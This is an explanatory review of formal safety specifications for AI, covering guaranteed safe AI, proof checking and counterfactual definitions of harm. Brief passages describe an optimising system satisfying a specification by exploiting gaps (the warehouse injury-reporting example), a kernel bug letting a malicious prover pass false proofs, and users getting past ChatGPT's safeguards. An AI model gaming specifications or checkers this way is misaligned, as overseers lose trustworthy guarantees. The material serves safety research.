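# Formal definitions of deception, harm, corrigibility and power-seeking as safety specifications for AI

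## What a formal safety specification is and what a proof against it shows

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects of a system are acceptable. Engineers routinely write them for robots, aircraft controllers and medical devices. A typical one is "the drone stays inside this region", which is either true or false for any given flight and concerns the drone's position, which instruments can measure. AI safety researchers have tried to write similar specifications for things that no instrument measures, such as whether an AI system harms people, deceives them, resists correction or gathers power.

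Definitions of harm grew out of the theory of causation and compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Definitions of deception model the deceiver and the deceived as players in a game, each with beliefs and goals. A corrigible system tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Research on corrigibility began with the question of how to design an agent that has no reason to protect its off switch. Measures of power estimate how much an agent could achieve under a wide range of goals. In each case the aim is to make "this system does not do X" exact enough for a computer to check. Much of the difficulty is that the exact statement may still fail to capture what people meant by X.

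### Why the statement carries the burden

Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. Those conditions may change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. A proof covers every case that falls under its statement, including cases nobody thought to test.

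People can check such a proof without reading it, even though it might run to millions of lines and an AI system would probably have written it. In a proof assistant, every step must follow from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks the steps mechanically. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof can be hard to find but easy to check. They note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker, so people don't need to understand the AI system or the proof. People do need to understand the checker and what the theorem states.

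AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs on a scale that would have seemed unrealistic when that paper appeared. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a company account from late 2026, dozens of agents running its model Claude took 11 days to write a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only mathematical input from humans was occasional high-level instructions. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads a multi-year human effort to do the same, confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The AI pipeline in *Beyond the Library* (2026) also produced machine-checked proofs across seven research papers, and it exposed a gap in a proof that a leading computer science conference had already published.

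Besides running the Fermat proof through Lean, the team used a separate tool to confirm that the theorem proved was the same as the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's community library. Without that comparison, all 13 million lines could have been correct and still have proved something else. The comparison is easy for Fermat because the statement fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A proof that an AI system harms nobody can't be checked this way, because no library contains an agreed statement of that property.

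The proof checker can also be wrong. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on mathematics and AI, calls the Lean compiler "an incorruptible referee", which is nearly right. But in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. According to the release note (Lean, 2026), an independent checker did not share the bug, but a researcher had built a proof that could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in that second checker. Such bugs matter for a safety case because the system under suspicion might itself be the prover. Still, a kernel is small and public, and people can repair it and write independent ones. Comparing checkers cannot reveal a wrong specification, because every checker will accept the proof that the system meets it.

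### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In May 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time grows. Under their definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

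Verifiers need a world model because people want to specify outcomes, such as the absence of harm. A rule such as "the program never outputs a password" concerns only inputs and outputs. But whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so a verifier needs some description of those consequences. The specification could instead forbid the chatbot from giving advice it believes to be harmful, but as Dalrymple and colleagues observe, checking this would require a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs.

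They rank candidate specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. The ranking is by how much safety each approach would give if it succeeded, which is a different thing from how feasible it is. Here is the scale, with a household robot as illustration:

| Level | What serves as the specification | For a household robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No stated requirement |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | A panel watches the robot and rates it |
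| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | "Hurt nobody", as a language model reads it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited, tractable properties | The arm moves slowly near any obstacle |
| 4 | Formal logic whose terms include learned neural components | The arm moves slowly near a person, with a trained classifier deciding what is a person |
| 5 | Parts synthesised by AI, all audited by humans | AI-drafted definitions of "contact" and "injury", each audited |
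| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | The robot causes no harm, under a general definition of harm |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Every preference anyone has about the robot, and about all else |

General definitions of harm, deception or corrigibility attempt level 6, or parts of it. Most working formal verification is at level 3. The paper gives attractive examples of what more could be done at that level, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

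The other two components, the world model and the verifier, also have scales. At level 0, the world model's assumptions are implicit in the training data. The next levels include black-box simulators and causal models that human experts have audited. At level 4, the model has been formally verified as a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model, so the specification must hold in all possible worlds. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and the low levels are forms of testing. A level 8 verifier can measure how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. Level 9 adds a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

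The one public programme that set out to build this is Safeguarded AI, which ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The plan was to show AI working in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025 the agency cancelled the programme's £18m machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive without it.

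By May 2026 Nora Ammann had taken over as director. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18m into open-source tools for modelling and proof, makes cybersecurity the initial focus, and judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme ends in late 2027. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and an outside team will attack each verified system. There is good precedent for this in an earlier American defence programme, where verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attack by professional testers, in one case aboard a manned helicopter. But on the scale above, this is level 3 work. Proofs have become easier to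 produce, but this has not led to a usable specification of harm, and the programme has started in a field where people already know how to write specifications.

### The basic formal tools

Most of the definitions rest on two kinds of mathematical object, one for causes and one for decisions over time.

A structural causal model is a set of variables linked by equations, with probabilities for the background variables that the equations don't explain. Suppose a robot looks after a houseplant. W is 1 if the robot waters the plant and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the plant lives and 0 if it dies. U is a background variable that is 1 if the plant rots when watered and thrives when dry, and 0 if the reverse is true, with even odds. Then L = 1 − U if W = 1, and L = U if W = 0. To find the effect of an action, we set W directly and calculate L. The plant lives with probability 0.5 whether we set W to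 1 or 0.

A counterfactual is what would have happened in this same case if something had been different. Suppose the robot watered the plant and it died. The first step is to infer the background condition, U = 1, from W = 1 and L = 0. The next is to set W to 0, keep U = 1, and recompute L, which gives L = 1. This plant would certainly have lived if left dry, even though a dry plant picked at random lives only half the time.

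In a rival model, watering makes no difference and a coin toss already settled decides whether each plant lives, so L = U whatever W is. Plants still live half the time, watered or not, so no experiment that waters plants at random could tell the two models apart, however many plants it used. Yet in the second model the dead plant would have died anyway. Whether watering made this plant worse off therefore depends on the equations, and the data alone can't show which equations are right. Definitions of harm that use counterfactuals have this problem too.

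A policy describes an agent's behaviour over time. It is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "water if the soil is dry, otherwise wait".

A Markov decision process describes the setting in which a policy operates: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the robot's case, the soil is either moist or dry, and a moist day earns a reward of 1 and a dry day 0. If the robot waters, the soil is moist the next day with probability 0.9; if it waits, the soil is certain to be dry the next day. The value of a policy is the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9 a day, "always water" has a value of 9.1 starting from moist soil and 8.1 starting from dry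 soil, while "always wait" has values of 1 and 0. A policy is optimal if it has the highest possible value from every state. Most work on power and shutdown uses Markov decision processes or some extension of them.

### What a proof inherits from its model

In the plant example, a specification could require that on each future day the soil is dry with probability at most 0.1. The policy "always water" is guaranteed to meet it, and the proof is one line, since each watering in the model fails with probability exactly 0.1. If the actual robot's tank leaks and watering fails with probability 0.3, the soil will be dry three days in ten. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to the model, which doesn't include the leak.

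Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this dependence. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification over n steps of the model. Then the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.90 over 100 steps, about 0.37 over 1,000, and less than one in ten thousand over 10,000. To keep the bound at 99 per cent over 1,000 steps, the model's error rate would have to be about one in 100,000 per step.

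The figure of 0.37 is a lower bound, because a system may behave acceptably even where the model is wrong. The formula assumes that the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors, is at most ε. If errors cluster, the true figure may be far higher. For example, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong throughout, and otherwise right throughout, gives a guarantee of 0.999. If we know only that each step's overall chance of error is at most 0.001, a thousand steps leave no guarantee (1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0), because the errors could be spread so that every run contains one. An agent that acts thousands of times a day soon reaches a thousand steps, and one that seeks out unusual situations may well raise ε.

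Modellers can build in some caution. If people are too complicated to predict, for example, the model can include a set of things each person might do, and the specification can be required to hold for all of them. If the set is too broad, however, there may be no useful policy that passes. Some critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which seems right. They also argue, less convincingly, that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This shows only that some system might contain such a model, not that people could have one they can read and audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could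 be both interpretable and highly accurate.

### Four questions for any definition

Systems engineers distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than a hundred conference participants, words the distinction this way. A machine-checked proof is the strongest kind of verification, but it contributes nothing to validation. Validating a definition of harm or deception means answering four questions.

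A formal definition should fit the clear cases, even though no formula will satisfy everyone about the borderline ones. A definition of harm, for example, should count a poisoning as harm and an ordinary refusal to give a stranger money as no harm. If it gets those cases wrong, a proof that a system causes no harm under that definition is of little interest.

An exact definition may still leave people to choose the variables, the range of goals, or the baseline against which harm is measured. One specification that Ammann gives as an example limits the probability that the system causes harm, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Whether a system counts as safe depends in large part on this baseline. Doing nothing is a natural baseline for software that recommends purchases. But if the controller of a car at motorway speed did nothing, the car would crash, so almost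 any steering would look harmless by comparison.

*Can it be checked?* A definition may depend on quantities nobody can measure, such as the system's beliefs, or on counterfactuals for which models that fit all the data give different answers, as with the houseplant. It may also require a calculation too large to run. Ammann notes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. Researchers in the programme hope to use certificates: compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies the property in question.

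*Does it hold when a capable system optimises against it?* A formula can match a concept well across ordinary behaviour but stop matching it when a system optimises for the formula. This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a company specifies that its warehouse system must cause no more than one reported injury a year, and tells the system to find the cheapest plan that complies. One plan leads to one injury a year, of which workers report 80 per cent, for an average of 0.8 reports. A cheaper plan leads to five injuries a year but makes the reporting form so tedious that workers report only 10 per cent of them, for an average of 0.5 reports. Both plans comply, so the system picks the cheaper one, and a verifier would correctly certify that it meets the specification.

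Machine-checked proof partly addresses this, because a system must be correct in all cases to satisfy a proof checker, not just in the test cases. Dalrymple, in the ARIA interview, therefore calls the checker's feedback much harder to game. The 2024 paper adds a second protection: its specifications can be fully satisfied, after which the system gains nothing by pushing further, whereas an open-ended reward always leaves more to gain. The warehouse specification is of this kind and both plans satisfy it, but the instruction to cut costs still led to a plan that exploits the gap between reported and actual injuries. As proofs become easier to produce, in Ammann's phrase, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and a capable system with some other goal will have reason to search for gaps there.

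## Harm as a worse outcome than a default action would have brought

An action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. This is called the counterfactual comparative account of harm, and it is the definition most widely accepted by philosophers. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg harms her because she would be able to walk if he had not hit her. An action benefits someone if that person would have been worse off without it.

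Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula that a computer can evaluate from a structural causal model. Their one change was to compare the action with a specific default action, which people have to name, because "without the action" leaves open what the agent would have done instead. The default might be a placebo for a drug, or standard clinical practice for a doctor's decision.

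### The formula

Suppose an agent takes action a in context x, and outcome y follows. The context is everything relevant that the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history. Write d for the default action. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_d = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(d, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that could have followed the default.

U is the affected person's utility function, which gives a number for how good each result is for them. U(a, x, y) is how well off they are, and U(d, x, y′) is how well off they would have been if the default had led to y′. Taking the maximum with zero counts only the cases where the default would have been better, so the chance that it would have turned out worse doesn't cancel any of the harm. Y_d is the outcome the default would have brought for this same person. Its probability is counterfactual because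 it is conditioned on what actually happened, as in the example of the dead houseplant.

Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, b. Before acting, an agent does not know y, so it calculates the expected harm by averaging h over the possible outcomes of a. The formula does not include intentions, and an agent can cause harm without knowing anything about the person's preferences.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

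In one example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so a total of 80 per cent recover. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Survival has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, and the default action is no treatment.

Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died untreated, so its expected harm is zero. For treatment 2, Richens and colleagues assume that a fifth of patients have a fatal allergy to the drug, and that this allergy is independent of the natural robustness that lets half of patients survive untreated. A patient who dies after treatment 2 therefore had a 50 per cent chance of surviving without it, so h is 0.5 for that patient. Since 20 per cent of patients die this way, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

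Treatment 2 also does more good. It saves 40 per cent of patients (0.5 × 0.8) who would otherwise have died, while treatment 1 saves 30 per cent (0.5 × 0.6). After subtracting harm, both come out 0.3 above no treatment. This is an instance of what Richens and colleagues call the harm-benefit trade-off, a theorem that holds for any action and any default:

E[U | a] − E[U | d] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

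An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm, in the sense that it will accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. According to the paper, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues build that preference into an agent by replacing U with a harm-penalised utility, V = U − λh, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent accepts an extra unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit. Treatment 1 has an expected V of 0.8 and treatment 2 has 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

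Penalising harm has different effects from penalising risk. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 through a clever trade, or cancel the investment and return $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the trade doesn't reduce variance. It raises the stake if the penalty is small and cancels the investment if the penalty is large. A harm-averse assistant, with "leave the investment alone" as its default, never cancels. But it makes the trade only if λ, the weight on the harm penalty, is above about 12, a threshold few people would have guessed. Below that, it multiplies Alice's stake by 20.

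### Objectives defined on outcomes alone

Most machine learning systems maximise the expected value of some score that depends on the context, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues call such scores, including reinforcement learning rewards and learned models of human ratings, factual objectives. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Maximising harm-penalised utility with a positive λ never leads to a strictly harmful action in any environment. However, they prove that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make maximising that objective strictly harmful, even if the system retrains after the change. The theorem requires only that, for the default and at least two other actions, the person's utility depends to some degree on the outcome and not just on the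 action.

A small example with two drugs, A and B, and two possible worlds shows the idea of the proof. In the first world, A works like treatment 1 and B like treatment 2, and in the second the roles are swapped. Each drug saves 80 per cent of patients in both worlds, so a score that depends only on actions and outcomes ranks the drugs the same way in both. Whichever drug ranks higher, in one of the worlds it kills one patient in ten who would have lived untreated, while the other drug saves just as many and kills nobody. If raters who knew the first world marked B down, the system would behave well in that world and badly in the second.

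Specifications that mention only outcomes have the same weakness. "At least 80 per cent of patients recover" is true of both drugs in both worlds. Proving it gives at best an upper limit on harm, because if at most 20 per cent of patients die, then at most 20 per cent die who would otherwise have lived. A stricter limit on deaths lowers the limit on harm but still does not distinguish a drug that fails to save patients from one that kills them.

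The theorem needs a small correction. No action does harm compared with itself, so an objective that always rewards the default action can never be strictly harmful. The proof compares two actions other than the default, so it applies to agents that have to choose between such actions. It shows that a bad change exists, but not that one is likely.

A more serious problem is that an agent with the proposed harm-penalised objective could not learn from data which of the example's two worlds it was in, because both produce identical data, even in perfect randomised trials. The result that such an agent is never strictly harmful assumes that it already has the right structural causal model. Changing the objective therefore helps only if somebody also knows the mechanism, for instance that the deaths after drug B are allergic reactions.

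### The dose study

Richens and colleagues tried the method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model fitted to data from randomised trials. The outcome was improvement in a patient's symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, small gains in effect brought large increases in expected harm. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, a dose with 0.2 per cent less effect had half the expected harm, and one with 2 per cent less effect had 90 per cent less.

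The 90 per cent reduction is in an expected harm that was already tiny. "Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms improved less than they would have without the drug, so side effects don't count. On the model's published parameters, expected harm at 19.3 mg is roughly 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an expected improvement of about 10.4 points. Because the harm is so small, λ had to be very large to move the dose by 2 mg. The calculation also assumes that other causes of variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same at a zero dose, so they cancel out. The study does show that the formula can be computed for a continuous dose and a continuous outcome, which matters for any definition that a verifier is supposed to use.

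### Choosing the default

Suppose clinical guidelines require treatment 1, but a doctor gives the patient nothing and the patient dies. The harm depends on the chosen default, even though the death and the causal model stay the same. It is zero if the default is no treatment, because the doctor followed the default, and 0.6 if the default is treatment 1, because that is the chance that treatment 1 would have cured this patient.

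Most people would choose the second default for the doctor and the first for a passing stranger, who failed to benefit the patient but did not harm him. Richens and colleagues accept this and offer no general method for choosing. They treat the default as an input that people supply along with the causal model and the utility function, much as a trial needs a comparison group before anyone can report an effect. They do not mean the default to be the morally right action, since that reading would excuse a standard treatment that kills by accident. In some cases people must also decide which causal paths to count, such as when a thief robs someone whom a second thief was about to rob.

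How harmful a drug is depends on what the patient would have had instead. For a safety specification, the freedom to choose this default is a risk. A developer who names the system's current policy as the default can prove that the current system causes zero harm, and the same proof would work for any system. A default of "do nothing" can also be too lenient, as with the motorway car.

### What trial data leave open

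A drug trial can't show whether a patient who died on the drug would have lived without it. Expected harm depends on the joint distribution of outcomes with and without the drug, meaning how likely each pair of outcomes is for the same person. The trial reveals only the separate distribution of each outcome.

The table gives three populations that would all produce the same trial result, with 50 per cent surviving untreated and 80 per cent surviving on the drug.

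| Patients who would | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| live either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| live only if treated | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| live only if untreated | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| die either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |

Population 1 corresponds to treatment 1, and population 2 to treatment 2 with the allergy independent of robustness. The third row gives expected harm. The figure of 0.1 assumes this independence. Without that assumption, expected harm can be anything from 0, if the allergy strikes only patients who were going to die anyway, to 0.2, if it strikes only robust patients.

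Richens and colleagues suggest a cautious way round this: penalise the highest harm compatible with the data. In the simple case of two actions and two outcomes, that is the smaller of two measurable numbers: the share who survive on the default and the share who die on the treatment. An agent that uses this upper bound respects its harm aversion whatever the true joint distribution. But the bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so a verifier working from trial results could not distinguish between them, which is what the definition is meant to do. Information about individual patients can narrow the range, and an allergy test would narrow it a lot here. Removing the remaining uncertainty requires assumptions about mechanism, which no experiment can confirm directly.

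### Three treatments that beat each other in a circle

Even with the joint distribution in hand, one popular way of using counterfactual harm leads to trouble. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, work through a hypothetical example with three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from worst to best:

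| Rank | Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death within a year | 1/6 | | |
| 2 | Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | | 1/2 | |
| 3 | Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | | | 5/6 |
| 4 | Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | | |
| 5 | Cured, with side effects | | 1/2 | |
| 6 | Cured, without side effects | | | 1/6 |

Their rule is to switch to a new treatment if it is at least as likely to leave a patient better off as worse off. Strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than no treatment, depending on the joint distribution of outcomes under the two options. Those who benefit are the half who are cured and anyone who develops resistant disease but would have died untreated. By the same calculation, between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital following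 the rule would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and later from strong to weak.

But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. After two switches that each passed the test, the hospital has ended up with a treatment that fails the same test when compared with the starting point. This cycle doesn't depend on an unusual joint distribution. One of the first two comparisons becomes a tie only if good outcomes under one treatment coincide with bad outcomes under the other as often as the numbers allow.

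The rule goes wrong because it counts people without weighing how much each one gains or loses, so being spared nausea counts as much as being spared death. The Richens formula multiplies each probability by the size of the loss, which is enough to prevent the circle. Suppose the hospital switches only if expected benefit is at least 1 + λ times expected harm. For any one patient, the loss in going straight from the first treatment to the third can't exceed the sum of the losses from first to second and from second to third. So if both smaller switches pass the test, the direct switch passes too.

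Fixing one default also works, because each treatment then has a single score, and a ranking by score cannot be circular. With no treatment as the permanent default, strong antibiotics harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients and weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6, so weak antibiotics always rank as more harmful. The objection therefore defeats a rule that counts harms and changes the default after every comparison, but not the Richens definition. Developers could easily adopt the defeated rule by accident. The specification "Each release leaves at least as many users better off as worse off, compared with the last release" sounds sensible, but a series of releases could satisfy it and still end with a version that most users would reject in favour of the original.

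Weighting by size makes the result depend heavily on the utility function. If utility is just the rank in the table, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. Every switch then brings equal expected benefit and harm, so any positive λ blocks it and patients stay on whichever treatment came first. Sawant and Stensrud give two other scales that keep the same ranking of outcomes. One sets both kinds of cure far above every form of the disease, which makes strong antibiotics best and no treatment worst. The other sets latent tuberculosis close to a cure, which reverses the order of the options.

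### Harm as a lower average

Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition that avoids counterfactuals about individuals. A treatment causes "interventionist" harm if its expected utility is lower than that of the existing standard of care. A randomised trial can measure both expected utilities without any assumption about the joint distribution of potential outcomes, and once people have agreed on a utility function, the ranking of treatments can't contain cycles.

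Under this definition, the harm-benefit theorem implies that a treatment is harmful only if its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Treatments 1 and 2 both raise survival from 50 to 80 per cent, so neither is harmful and the definition does not distinguish between them. A drug that killed 10 per cent of patients and saved 11 per cent would not count as harmful either.

There is a decent argument that this is right. Sawant and Stensrud stress that nobody can know before treatment which patients would suffer counterfactual harm. A patient choosing between treatments 1 and 2 has an 80 per cent chance of surviving with either, so if she cares only about survival, she has no reason to prefer one. But "first, do no harm" has traditionally meant that it is worse for a doctor to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and the two deaths count equally in an average. People who want an AI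 system to observe this distinction need the counterfactual definition and a causal model they are willing to defend. If they only want the system to leave people better off on average, the interventionist definition is much easier to check.

### Uses in decision support and reinforcement learning

Researchers who have applied counterfactual harm have mostly dealt with the missing joint distribution by making assumptions about it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give a human expert a shortlist of possible answers and require the expert to choose from it. Shortlists can raise average accuracy, but they do harm when they omit the correct answer and the expert would have chosen it alone.

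Straitouri and colleagues define harm by comparing the expert's unaided answer with the one the same expert would have given with the shortlist, whereas the Richens formula starts from the answer given with the system in use. Averaged over all cases, the two definitions give the same number, but Straitouri and colleagues can estimate it before anyone deploys the system. They assume that an expert who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that still contains it. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the expert was right alone and the shortlist omits the right answer, and both conditions can be checked using records of unaided work. No experiment can test the assumption, because it concerns what the same person would have done on the same occasion. A weaker version, that success rates are no lower with the shorter list, is testable, but it yields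 only upper and lower bounds on harm, which are often far apart.

With the stronger assumption, they could set the length of the shortlists to keep expected harm below a chosen limit, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. They tested this on noisy photographs that people had to sort into 16 categories, using 32,431 unaided answers from 145 participants and 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants who had shortlists. Every system that removed options caused some harm, and the settings with the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1 per cent. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a usable guarantee about counterfactual harm. It was possible because the task was narrow and a system could do harm only by leaving the right answer off a list.

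Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to sequences of decisions. At each step they estimate the harm rate, which is the probability that the chosen action brings a worse outcome than a reference action would have, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. To estimate it from data, they assume a particular form for the joint distribution of the two outcomes, including a correlation ρ that they cannot estimate from the data. The harm rate depends heavily on ρ. Suppose an action brings an average outcome of 6 and the reference action 5, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is 24 per cent if ρ is 0, 16 per cent if ρ is 0.5 and about 1 per cent if ρ is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

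They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A policy trained without the penalty had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27 per cent. With ρ at 0, a moderate penalty lowered the outcome to 5.32 and the harm rate to 12 per cent, and a heavier one lowered them to 5.10 and 6.5 per cent. Both penalised policies did far better than the treatments in the records, which had an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38 per cent. However, the training and the scoring were both based on the assumed joint distribution. The reported harm rate for the unpenalised policy is also the same for every value of ρ, although the formula depends on ρ. The results therefore don't show how much the measured harm would change if the assumption were wrong.

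Li and colleagues also prove a bound on harm, but it limits only how far the learned policy's harm rate can differ from that of the best penalised policy, whose own harm rate may be high. Their measure also compares outcomes one step at a time, starting from whatever state the person is in. A drug might make patients feel better this month but leave them dependent on it by the next. The first dose would count as harmless because the patient feels better than on the reference treatment, and later doses would too because by then stopping would be worse. The harm rate would be zero at every step, even though the patient may end up much worse off than if they had never taken the drug.

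## Harm as causing an outcome below a default level

In 2012, the philosopher Ben Bradley objected to the counterfactual comparative account of harm with a case of pre-emption, in which one cause produces an effect that a second cause was about to produce. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him if he had still been alive. Because Batman would have died without the heart attack too, the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which seems wrong. Bradley's other serious objection was that, on this account, every failure to benefit someone counts as harm.

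*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) tries to answer both objections. It handles pre-emption by using a finer definition of causation than "it would not have happened otherwise". It handles failures to benefit by using a default level of wellbeing, so that only an outcome below that level can count as harm.

### Actual causation

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one caused the other. The simplest test is the "but-for" test, under which Batman's heart attack caused his death if he would not have died without it. Halpern's modified version of a definition he developed with Judea Pearl lets us run this test while keeping some other facts as they were.

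Take a structural causal model M and a context c, which gives the values of the background variables. Together they settle everything that happens. Then X = x, rather than X = x′, is an actual cause of O = o, rather than O = o′, if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and O = o both happened. In symbols, (M, c) ⊨ X = x ∧ O = o, where ⊨ means that the formula on the right is true in the setting on the left.
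- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, such that the outcome would have been o′ if X had been x′ and W had stayed at w. In symbols, (M, c) ⊨ W = w and (M, c) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] O = o′, where o′ differs from o.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2 by itself. This keeps irrelevant events out of the cause.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

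In Batman's case, let H = 1 if he has a heart attack and B = 1 if the cannonball hits him. S = 1 if his heart stops, so S = H. K = 1 if the cannonball kills him, which requires a hit while his heart is still beating, so K = B ∧ ¬S. D = 1 if he dies, which happens if his heart stops or the cannonball kills him, so D = S ∨ K. In the story, H, B, S and D are all 1 and K is 0. If we set H to 0 and recompute, S becomes 0, K becomes 1 and Batman still dies, so the but-for test fails. But the cannonball did not kill him in the story, so we can hold K at 0. If we then set H to 0, Batman lives. AC2 therefore holds with W = {K}, and the heart attack caused his death.

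This result depends on having K in the model. If the model has only H, B and D, with the equation D = H ∨ B, no variable is useful to hold fixed, and only the heart attack and the cannonball together count as a cause.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of actual causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions the most influential, but reviews four competing versions of the AC2 condition, one of them by Beckers. For two decades, researchers have proposed new definitions in response to counterexamples, only for new counterexamples to follow, and some philosophers now argue for accepting several notions of causation. Beckers and colleagues believe that most of their analysis would work with any of these definitions, though a machine-checked proof would have to use a specific one.

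### From causing to harming

The definition of harm adds two things to the causal model: a utility U(o) between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility d. The default here is a level of wellbeing, whereas in the Richens formula it is an action. X = x harms a person if

- **H1.** U(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default; and
- **H2.** for some alternative x′ and outcome o′, X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and U(o) < U(o′).

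It *strictly* harms them if, for that same alternative,

- **H3.** U(o) ≤ U(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have brought with nothing held fixed.

If Batman's default is being alive, the heart attack harmed him. It also strictly harmed him, because he would have died without it too, and H3 is met when the two outcomes are equally bad.

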